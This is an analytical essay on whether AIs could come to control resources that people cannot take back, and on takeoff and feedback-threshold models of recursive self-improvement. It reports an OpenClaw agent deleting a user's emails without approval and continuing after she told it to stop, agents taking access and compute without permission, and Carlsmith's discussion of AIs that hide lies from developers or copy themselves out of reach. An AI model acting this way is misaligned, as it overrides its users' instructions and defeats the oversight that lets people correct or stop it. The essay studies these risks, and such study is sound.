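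Jedlička's objection that such scenarios leave out organised opposition is serious here. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they mostly describe pressures that would make this harder and don't show that it would fail. They suggest measuring what share of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. Both figures would help test premise 3. It would help at least as much to measure how long a firm takes to resume work it has given to an AI, since firms may still be able to take back the decisions they delegate.

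### What people have handed over so far

In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on the social network X. The gift shows that someone will give an AI money for very little in return. But a chatbot can't legally own Bitcoin, and its creator, Andy Ayrey, could switch it off, so the money was as much a gift to his project as to an AI.

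People have since given personal agents much wider access. OpenClaw is a free AI agent that runs on its user's computer with the same permissions as the user's account. It connects to a model such as Claude and takes orders through messaging apps. TechTarget's *OpenClaw and Moltbook explained* reports that the engineer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 and that it soon became one of the fastest-growing projects on GitHub.

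Sims reports in *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life* that users have to give OpenClaw access to their files, apps and logins to get the full benefit, and that some have given it their credit card details. A security company found that a fifth of its clients were using OpenClaw, possibly without their IT departments' approval. Zvi adds in *Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw* that it acts without asking by default and that its scheduled tasks run every half hour. Steinberger himself said that it wasn't a polished product and that users should understand the risks.

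These users did not face the pressure the careful freight firm faced. Some of them, Zvi jokes, had almost no email for an agent to manage. They handed over their accounts because it was convenient or fun. This suggests that, at least for small amounts of access, premise 3 can hold with less competitive pressure than Growiec and Prettner describe.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It deleted or archived hundreds without her approval. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that an agent's working memory holds only a limited amount of text. Yue's inbox filled that memory, the software compressed the earlier contents, and her instruction was lost.

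Yue told the agent to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer and end the processes by hand, as she recounts in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. She said she had become overconfident because the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. This is a tiny example of what Sotala describes, in which people release an AI because they are confident in it. The approval step also disappeared without anyone deciding to drop it, a possibility the freight example leaves out.

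She did eventually take back her resources, but too late to save many of the emails. According to Tom's Hardware, other users told her that OpenClaw has a built-in one-word command, "stop", which she apparently hadn't used. An owner's ability to take back resources therefore depends partly on knowing how. Hers also depended on being able to reach the machine on foot, which someone renting a server in another country can't do.

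Later products gave users somewhat better control. In June OpenClaw gained phone apps that connect to the user's own installation (Priyadarshini, 2026, *OpenClaw lands on Android and iOS*). In July Claude became able to enter users' passwords, with their permission, without seeing them (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Claude can now enter all your passwords for you*). An agent that never sees a password can't keep it for later, so the user can let it use an account and still revoke that access. If designs like this become normal, AI systems could operate far more resources without increasing the number that users can't take back.

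### Whether an AI could talk people into giving

An AI might also obtain resources by asking for them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and paid them £140 an hour. They told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

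Of the experiment's 2,888 participants, 1,528 had a text conversation with the AI and 1,019 with a canvasser, while 341 in a control group chatted about something unrelated. Each participant could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

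This is strong evidence that an AI can persuade people to give away small sums in a short conversation. It is weaker evidence that people would give an AI resources of its own, because the money went to a well-known charity, the researchers chose the goal, and nobody could lose more than a pound. When the researchers offered participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. An AI that needed continuing support would have to keep persuading people.

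In a separate part of the study, on political opinions, the AI beat elite debaters until the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed. It then did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver, so a platform could probably reduce that advantage by limiting the length and pace of messages. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that power may go to the companies that build persuasive AI, because they decide what it argues for. The companies would then gain influence through a system they could still withdraw.

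### Revocation, ownership and correction

The simplest objection to premise 3 is that owners can revoke access. They often do so; OpenAI paused its own models, for example, and a user can cancel an agent's credit card in minutes. The objection is convincing as long as the owner notices the problem, can reach the system and can manage without it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that owners will become less able to manage without AI over time. None of the cases here involves a large organisation trying and failing to take a function back from an AI.

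An AI could control resources even if, as a related objection holds, it can't legally own them. The manager of a pension fund may direct billions of dollars that belong to other people, and an AI could do the same for a company whose human director signs whatever it produces. Ownership still matters because banks, courts and land registries deal with legal owners, and they can freeze an account or return an asset. People could therefore use the law to take resources back, but only if someone wanted to.

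Another obstacle for an AI that tries to gain power is that people may notice and intervene, which Carlsmith calls correction. If a laboratory notices that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, it can shut the AI down. Removing a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder. Weak systems are the most likely to be caught, so he expects early attempts to serve as warnings. The agents that took access and compute without permission in 2026 fit this pattern fairly well, since people caught and stopped them.

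Carlsmith thinks warnings may not be enough. Developers may train away the behaviour they can see and leave its cause in place. An AI penalised for lying may learn only to avoid lies that developers can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which attempts would fail, so warnings could become rarer even if the danger has grown. Some organisations may also ignore the warnings because they expect to profit. He compares the problem to climate change, where scientists reached broad agreement in the 1980s but emissions remained a problem decades later.

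People are also best at correcting behaviour that looks wrong. Nobody would be alarmed if an AI arranged another 10,000 shipments at a good price, yet this is how the manufacturer in the earlier example lost its buyers. Carlsmith's objection therefore applies strongly to an AI that grabs resources openly, but much less to one that people keep giving more responsibility.

On the evidence to late 2026, people readily let AI operate their resources, sometimes with very little supervision. The claim that people will become unable to take back important resources still depends mainly on arguments about competition and lost skills. Those arguments are plausible, but law, insurance and better tools for revoking access could weaken them. Premise 3 is therefore reasonable as a prediction of what may happen without such measures, but not as a description of what has already happened.

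### Giving AIs property on purpose

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people should let AIs own things. They use a simple game between humanity and an AI whose goals conflict with ours. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down or forcibly retraining it. The table gives humanity's payoff first, in arbitrary units.

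| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If the AI leaves people alone, they get 5,000 by attacking it and 3,000 by holding back. If it attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better for them either way, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back.

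Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and hold property, so that both sides can gain from trade. An AI that can't keep what it earns gains little from trading. If trade raised the value of peace above 5,000 for each side, neither would want to attack a peaceful partner. Each would still want to attack if it expected the other to, so rights would make peace possible without guaranteeing it. The proposal is attractive because it might work even if nobody had solved the problem of giving AI acceptable goals.

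The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar conclusion from economics. He expects AIs to outcompete people at work, after which people would live on shares, taxes and government payments. All of these depend on existing law surviving, so he wants AIs to have a stake in it. People would start out owning the factories, the power contracts and the compute, and an AI that leased these would grow faster than one that tried to build everything itself. Patel compares this to working Americans, who pay for strangers' retirement mainly because it is easier than leaving or breaking the law. He also thinks people should respect the wellbeing of AIs for its own sake.

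The main argument against the proposal is that it would bring about what premise 3 predicts. If an AI owned a data centre, its former owner would have no right to take it back, and a court would protect the AI's possession. Kulveit and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite policy, which would limit what AIs may own and which markets they may enter. They admit that such limits would probably not fully work, because companies would have strong reasons to evade them and countries without them might grow faster.

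They also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landowners, who began the industrial revolution rich and powerful but lost much of their power to entrepreneurs. People who owned most of the world's capital when AGI arrived might lose power similarly, even if every contract were honoured. The tax that pays for retirement in Patel's comparison has powerful defenders, since retired people vote and have working relatives. It is unclear who would defend a tax on AIs once AIs did most of the work and staffed most of the government.

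Salib and Goldstein's game assumes that each side could badly hurt the other and that people have something worth trading for. Both assumptions are reasonable for an early AGI. If AIs later became much stronger and built their own factories, they would have less to lose from attacking people and less to gain from trading with them, but they would still own whatever the law had allowed them to acquire.

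## What threshold models of takeoff assume

How soon AIs could become that much stronger depends partly on whether they speed up their own development. AI already helps with AI research, so a better AI makes the next improvement come sooner. In threshold models of takeoff, this help eventually reaches a feedback threshold, where it is strong enough to keep progress accelerating. Crossing that threshold doesn't require a capability jump, meaning a rise in what AI can do far above the earlier trend. The models also make assumptions about who supplies the hardware, which matter a great deal to the argument about voluntary provision.

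### Fermi's pile

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the figures behind its comparison with nuclear fission. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. The outcome depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. If k is 0.5, a hundred neutrons lead to 50 more, then 25, and the reaction dies out after producing another hundred in total. If k is 0.9, it produces another 900 before it dies out. If k is above 1, each generation is larger than the last and the reaction sustains itself. Adding bricks raised k by giving each neutron more chances to hit a uranium atom before it left the pile.

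Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. As his team added layer 57, they put in rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. On 2 December they pulled one rod out six inches at a time. Each time, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. After they pulled it a further twelve inches, k passed 1. The level rose without a jump, as it had before, but this time it kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until they shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. That is about fourteen doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase, with k at only 1.0006.

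The reaction was slow much more because some neutrons arrive late than because k was only slightly above 1. About 0.6% of the neutrons come from the decay of short-lived fission products rather than directly from fission. Without these late neutrons, k was 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow until they arrived. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast as it did.

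In Yudkowsky's comparison, an AI is "prompt critical" if it can turn its gains into further gains without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. It might rewrite its own software, or buy or steal access to vastly more hardware on existing servers. It designs better processors and builds the means to make them only later. He therefore assumes that the hardware already exists and that the AI can get it quickly. If the AI buys access, the servers' owners are providing it voluntarily, so even the best-known threshold account allows for some provision.

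Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, and sets out two other possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more computing, and AI soon stops being worth improving. In an "intelligence combustion", a view he attributes roughly to Hanson, AI takes over more and more of the world's mental work and economic growth speeds up gradually. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate when his pile would go critical, but nobody can do the same for AI. Yudkowsky also notes that uranium bricks don't try to push the cadmium rod back out, whereas an AI might have reasons to get around whatever is holding it back.

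### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's version in *Superintelligence* is more general. An AI's rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The crossover is the point after which most of the effort comes from the AI itself.

Suppose people supply 10 units of effort a month, the AI supplies as many units as its ability score, and each extra point of ability takes 10 units. At a score of 9 the AI gains 1.9 points a month, and at 11 it gains 2.1. Between those scores it passes the crossover, where it starts to supply more effort than people do, but the pace hardly changes. The pace keeps rising after that if each point still takes 10 units.

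Now suppose that each point gets harder to gain in proportion to ability, so that it takes 10 units at a score of 10 and 90 units at a score of 90. The AI gains 2 points a month at the crossover but only 1.1 at a score of 90, even though it then does nine-tenths of the work. An AI can therefore pass the crossover and slow down. Good's prediction that machines able to design machines would unquestionably bring an explosion has the same problem, because it leaves out how fast the remaining improvements get harder.

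Bostrom's equation has no separate term for hardware. New machines count as extra optimization power if they run more AI researchers, and they lower recalcitrance if the AI improves just by running on more of them. The equation is the same whether the AI steals the machines or its owners buy them. But a fast takeoff needs recalcitrance to stay low, and once the easiest remaining improvement is more hardware, keeping it low depends on there being more hardware to buy, borrow or steal.

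### Deriving the feedback threshold

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it can do on a fixed set of computers. Let r be the number of times S doubles when research input doubles once. If r is 1.2, a doubling of research input brings 1.2 doublings of S.

Improvements usually get harder to find. If software doubles r times for each doubling of research input, then each doubling of software needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. That is 1.78 times as much if r is 1.2, and 2.38 times if r is 0.8.

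Suppose AI does all the research labour and the number of computers stays the same. When S doubles, those computers do twice as much research. At r = 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times the work, but with twice the labour it takes only 89% as long. At r = 0.8, it needs 2.38 times the work, so it takes 19% longer. The growth rate of S is proportional to S^(1 − 1/r). The feedback threshold in this simple case is r = 1, because above it the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves.

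If the first doubling takes four months, the next four go as follows.

| Months taken | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Third | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Fourth | 2.8 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Fifth | 2.5 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Total | about 16 | 20 | about 29 |

At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula fits an infinite number of doublings into about 37 months. No real system can do that, so r must fall or some other limit must stop the process before then. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the software is still 32 times better after 29 months, so takeoff can still be fast when r is below the threshold.

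The growth rate doesn't jump when r passes 1. After a doubling that takes four months, the next takes 4.06 months if r is 0.98 and 3.95 months if r is 1.02, a difference of about three days. By the tenth doubling, more than three years after the start, the times are 4.5 and 3.5 months. The people running the project might not know for a year or more that r had passed 1.

The derivation assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much in the same time. Trammell (2026) doubts this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of them could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test each improvement, probably over several rounds.

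Better ways of dividing the work can raise this limit, and Trammell gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example. If such methods improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may come later, or research may settle at a faster but steady rate of growth. An r above 1 therefore no longer guarantees acceleration on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 still rules it out. Trammell also expects a large one-time gain when AI takes over from human researchers, because copies of an AI start with the same knowledge and can share their records immediately.

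Threshold models also assume that AI improves every part of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect temporary spurts instead. Suppose that training a model has two necessary parts, each taking half the computing, and that AI can improve only the second. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for the second part, training would be only twice as efficient, and progress would then stall until the first part improved.

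AI may also get much better at some kinds of work than at others. Cunningham and colleagues think runaway improvement is more likely in tasks with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and software, than in the abilities that matter across the economy. An AI that became superhuman at speeding up algorithms would not automatically be good at other skills that matter for power, such as winning allies or running a supply chain. Cunningham and colleagues accept, however, that narrow progress might spill over into broader abilities.

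### When research also needs compute

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. Suppose labour and experimental compute have equal weight in research, so that doubling either one raises research input by 41% and doubling both doubles it. Suppose also that r is still 1.2, which was comfortably above the threshold before.

If compute stays fixed, growth now slows. Doubling the software doubles the labour but raises total research input by only 41%, while the next doubling needs 78% more work. Each doubling therefore takes 26% longer than the last, and five of them take about 33 months instead of 16. On fixed compute, r would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate.

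Now let the compute for experiments grow at a steady rate. Software growth then settles at a steady rate too. At that rate, research input grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty:

software growth ÷ r = ½ × software growth + ½ × compute growth

With r = 1.2, software grows 1.5 times as fast as compute, or 3 times as fast if the machines that run the AI researchers multiply at the same rate. The world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If a developer's experimental compute grew that fast, its software would double about every 4.7 months. If its suppliers stopped providing more compute, software growth would fade again.

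Acceleration would last only if people supplied more compute as the AI progressed. In this example, they would need to add about 59% more experimental compute for every doubling of software to hold the pace steady, and more than that to accelerate it. Whether the same software is above the threshold could therefore depend on whether investors respond to each advance with more money.

Voluntary provision may allow an AI project to reach the feedback threshold and stay above it, so the two are not really alternatives. This doesn't affect the weak conclusion, but it makes it harder to use provision to defend the strong one, because the more readily people supply compute in response to good results, the more likely the combined process is to accelerate.

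Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar result with a model of the whole economy. Better technology helps research in other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the explosion comes within six years.

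Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic loop can also run through a single company. A better model brings in more revenue, the company buys more chips, and the chips help produce a better model, even if the effect on national output is too small to notice. They think this is already happening, though they add that investors fund most of the developers' spending based on their expectations. In principle, the loop could sustain an acceleration without AI doing any research. Trammell and Korinek similarly find that machines that could build more machines would raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough alone.

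Feedback loops that depend on construction are slow, rather like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile, and people can stop the construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

This counts against a takeoff within weeks, except at a company that can reassign enough hardware it already owns. In the example, a company that quadrupled its experimental compute this way would immediately double its pace of research. Its research would then slow, but the company might have made several advances by then.

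### How far AI labour can replace compute

The half weight in the example above is a guess, and so is the assumption that it stays at a half. Economists use a number called ρ (rho) to describe how easily one input can replace another, and in the example ρ = 0. This means that research can grow without limit as labour increases, even with compute fixed. A hundred times as much labour does ten times as much research, and a million times as much does a thousand times as much.

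If ρ is −0.5 and the two inputs start with equal weight, the same hundredfold increase in labour raises research by a factor of only 3.3. Even unlimited labour could not raise it more than fourfold, because the AI researchers would spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments. Tom Davidson uses −0.5 in a model discussed below, arguing that it fits the most similar cases in economics. If ρ is much closer to zero, or positive, a company could make a lot of progress with the hardware it has.

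The direct evidence on how well labour replaces compute at AI companies is poor. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of the two, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

Company spending suggests that experiments matter. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of models it released. But people did most of the thinking then, and they were expensive. AI researchers that cost almost nothing might plan each experiment much more carefully, or find methods that work on a small scale. Nobody has yet seen what a company does with a thousand times as much labour and the same number of chips.

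Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. They estimate that efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold a year at a small scale. If the best new ideas help only with more training compute, an AI that produced many of them on fixed hardware would soon stop improving.

Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but suggest another explanation. Researchers may have looked for methods suited to ever larger runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If the hardware stopped growing, they or their AI systems would look for other methods.

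A laboratory could help narrow the disagreement by randomly giving some of its teams extra labour and others extra compute, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues concede that this experiment would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour in place of extra people. A cheaper but much weaker method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

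### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson combined these questions in one large model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the report in plain language.

The model ranks AI systems by the effective compute it takes to train them. Davidson uses it to estimate how long the world would take to get from AI that can do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of it. The estimate covers only what AI is able to do, and companies might take much longer to put it to use. His central estimate is about three years, followed within another year by AI that far surpasses people.

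The answer depends on how much more effective compute the second AI needs and how fast effective compute grows. Davidson's estimates of the amount needed range from ten to a billion times as much, with the most weight around ten thousand. In the model, AI does an increasing share of the research on software and chips, so growth speeds up as the second AI gets closer.

Investment also speeds up in Davidson's model. At first only a few adventurous investors pay for large training runs, and spending grows at its existing rate. Then impressive demonstrations convince everyone that AI is valuable, at a moment he calls "wakeup". After that, spending grows about as fast as munitions production in wartime, or as fast as the chip industry has ever grown. The model therefore assumes a sudden change in what investors believe, though the AI's abilities can rise smoothly throughout.

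Davidson guessed that wakeup would come around 2034. That looks several years too late, given that four companies alone planned to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Astral Codex Ten suggests that wakeup is gradual and that a single date was a modeling convenience.

An example from Davidson's work shows why the last stage could be so fast. Suppose 20,000 people work on AI software and double its quality every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 years of work. By the time AGI arrives, the easier improvements are gone, and a doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or 4 million years. But training an AI takes far more compute than running it. On Davidson's assumptions, a tenth of the machines that trained the first AGI could run 100 million copies of it. If all the copies could work usefully at once, they would do 4 million years of work in about two weeks. Davidson estimates that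 the first doubling would take about a month.

Trammell's objection applies fully here, since 100 million researchers would need an extraordinary amount of coordination. But the example still matters for the argument about resources, because the developer doesn't need anyone to give it more compute when the acceleration begins. Investors have already paid for the machines as part of the training run, and may have had no idea what else the machines would do.

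The model has sixteen main quantities and fifty lesser ones, all educated guesses. Astral Codex Ten found that changing them easily shifts the predicted date of AGI but less easily removes the burst of rapid progress. The burst disappears if extra AI researchers add very little because they can't work in parallel, or if tasks that AI can't do hold up progress. It also disappears under the model's own "conservative" settings. Those settings are not absurd, so the model shows that a fast takeoff is plausible but not that it is very likely.

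Davidson also assumes that ability depends smoothly on effective compute. Yudkowsky and his colleagues think that somebody may invent a new kind of AI that works far better than existing methods. In that case, people could learn little about how long they had from the three-year gap between 20% and 100%.

### Estimates from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made one of the most careful attempts so far to find out whether AI has crossed the threshold. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In their calculation, three things determine whether it happens.

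The first is r, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 1 because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year, as did staff and experimental compute. The second is how much a model improves when algorithms become more efficient. They measure this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many tests and rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of efficiency. The third is how much each extra point on the index raises research effort.

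With r at 1, each further doubling of efficiency needs twice the research effort. For progress to continue at the same pace unaided, an improvement of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have been at the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

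To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher. Between the two models, Anthropic's staff went from no clear benefit from AI to a reported fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point. At the threshold, the same 16 points would have brought a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

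The conclusion is sensitive to the estimates used. One estimate from February 2026 is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the 9% feedback. However, the fourfold gain comes from staff self-reports, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also covers only labour, which is one part of research. If labour has half the weight, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, which gives a feedback of about 4% a point. With all these corrections, the feedback is still below the threshold, but not by a reliable margin.

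In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They don't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### AI's share of the research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. Until 2023 people wrote the code, then chatbots supplied short pieces of it, and from 2025 agents wrote and edited whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites figures Anthropic published in June 2026, which show that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the first release of its coding agent, and that code output per person was eight times as high.

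These measures are a poor guide to how strong the feedback is. Code is only part of research, and an AI may write long programs where a person would have written short ones. A person may also have decided what every line should do. Outsiders would probably have noticed if eight times as much code had meant eight times as much progress.

Anthropic has also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of its own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. This is closer to what takeoff models assume, because deciding what to do next is the part of research that people most often expect to keep for themselves. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and choosing one step well is much less than completing a project.

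OpenAI's figures measure its spending. The company said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the last rise came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI is unlikely to spend this much on something useless. But it hasn't published the share of compute that grew a hundredfold, which may have started very small. The growth also means that research inputs have been increasing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would make r lower than they estimated.

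Tests of AI working alone show more modest results. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4%, to improve on the March 2026 record. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

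METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain. The models started from a program that many people had already optimised, which also makes the test informative. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. If the comparison is right, a new model brings a burst of easy improvements, and progress then stops until people or a better model can make harder ones. A company could see several such bursts without being close to a self-sustaining acceleration.

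In the newest evidence, an autumn review of Anthropic, METR found that progress was running at about twice its earlier pace and attributed most of the gain to the use of AI. That is a large effect, but the pace may stay at this new level rather than keep rising. To tell whether Anthropic is near the threshold, METR would need to measure the gain from each new model separately and see whether it reaches something like 15% a point. It would also need to know how the company divides its research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues have asked developers to publish those figures, and could find almost none for AI labour.

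## Whether AI capability rises in jumps

AI research could pass the feedback threshold even if AI's abilities rose quite smoothly. But a jump in capability could take a laboratory past the threshold years before anyone expected it. The strong conclusion therefore depends partly on whether such jumps are rare, as Paul Christiano expected in his 2018 essay.

### A slightly worse version first

Christiano argues that it is usually easier to do something slightly worse than to do it well, so if many people are trying to build an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly less capable one first. He argues that this earlier system would bring economic growth almost as fast, and military power almost as great, as the more capable one. The world would therefore change a great deal before the most powerful AI arrived, and whoever built it would already have strong competitors.

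Each step can fail separately. The first requires many people to be working on the problem, because a lone inventor may skip stages that a larger group would have filled in. The second requires the lesser version to be useful, and some things, such as bridges, are useless until they are finished.

Christiano would test this prediction by whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, which is how he defines a slow takeoff. Scott Alexander, who blogs at Astral Codex Ten, reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

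### What the output test measures

The world could fail this test without any jump in AI's abilities. The forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI might add very little to the economy until shortly before it dominates, even if it grows steadily.

Suppose people produce 100 units a year and AI can replace them in any job, so total output is what people make plus what AI makes. If AI's output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI also makes 100 units, and total output goes from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling begins, AI makes about 1 unit, so total output rises from about 101 to 200 over those four years. If what people make also grew slightly, total output would fully double in that time, and the world would narrowly pass the test of completing a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins.

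If AI's output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling takes the total from 150 to 300. Over the previous four years, the total grew only from about 100 to 150, so this case fails the test even though AI's output grew at the same rate throughout.

The tripling case comes from a comment under the post, written by someone who identifies as the test's author. The commenter had raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, by this test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. But nearly all of that probability was for cases close to the boundary, and the commenter gave really abrupt scenarios less than 10%. People and AI working together may also produce more than their separate outputs combined. That would raise output earlier and make the test easier to pass, though another participant thinks the effect is small enough to ignore.

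A failed test would therefore be poor evidence of a capability jump. The test is better suited to judging whether people will see large economic effects before AI becomes overwhelming.

### Humans and other apes

Evolution seems to be a counterexample to Christiano's argument. According to Alexander, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. The second took about seven million years, which is short by evolutionary standards. If the 500 million years since animals began to diversify were scaled down to the seventy years of AI research, those seven million would last about one year. Alexander calls this comparison forced, and there is no obvious reason why the two histories should have the same proportions.

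Yudkowsky, who had already used the example of humans to argue against Hanson, doesn't rely on those proportions. Natural selection had time to change only a modest number of genes, and it favoured our ancestors for making handaxes and outwitting one another, yet the resulting brains could also do nuclear physics. AI may likewise have a missing ingredient, or "secret sauce", that opens up many abilities at once. A laboratory that discovered this ingredient could turn a mediocre system into a very capable one with little warning. On this view, the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew at all rather than improving one that flew badly.

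Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for what humans became good at. A chimpanzee has little need to design tools, do science or build up a culture, so simple changes that would have helped with these could go unused for millions of years. Evolution also can't select a trait for its future benefits. It favours traits that help an individual leave descendants, and an individual gains little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even if the group eventually gains enormously. Once such abilities began to matter, they could improve very quickly. Alexander compares this to a company with excellent products whose sales soar when it finally sets up a sales department, but only because it had neglected something obvious.

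AI developers want useful systems, so Christiano expects them to make any simple improvement as soon as they can. Quintin Pope makes a related argument in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* Almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only a slight change in the species' genes carries over. Humans gained a great deal by teaching their children. AI developers already reuse data, code and trained models from one system to the next, so they have no equally large loss left to fix.

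### Whether people would overlook a simple improvement

The researcher Richard Ngo criticised Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He thinks the reply depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will keep making all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs. Ngo gave the first claim a 50% probability and the second 30%, and stressed how uncertain these numbers were.

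Ngo doubted the first claim partly because no other animal has anything like human culture. Christiano suggested in reply that perhaps evolution failed to select for a useful skill. Alternatively, culture may have been of little use to animals that copied one another badly. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about ten learners before somebody gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about twenty. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more useful, even if evolution had been selecting for it all along. Ngo gave this explanation a 40% probability, compared with 45% for Christiano's and 15% for the possibility that cultural skills were too complex for other animals to acquire.

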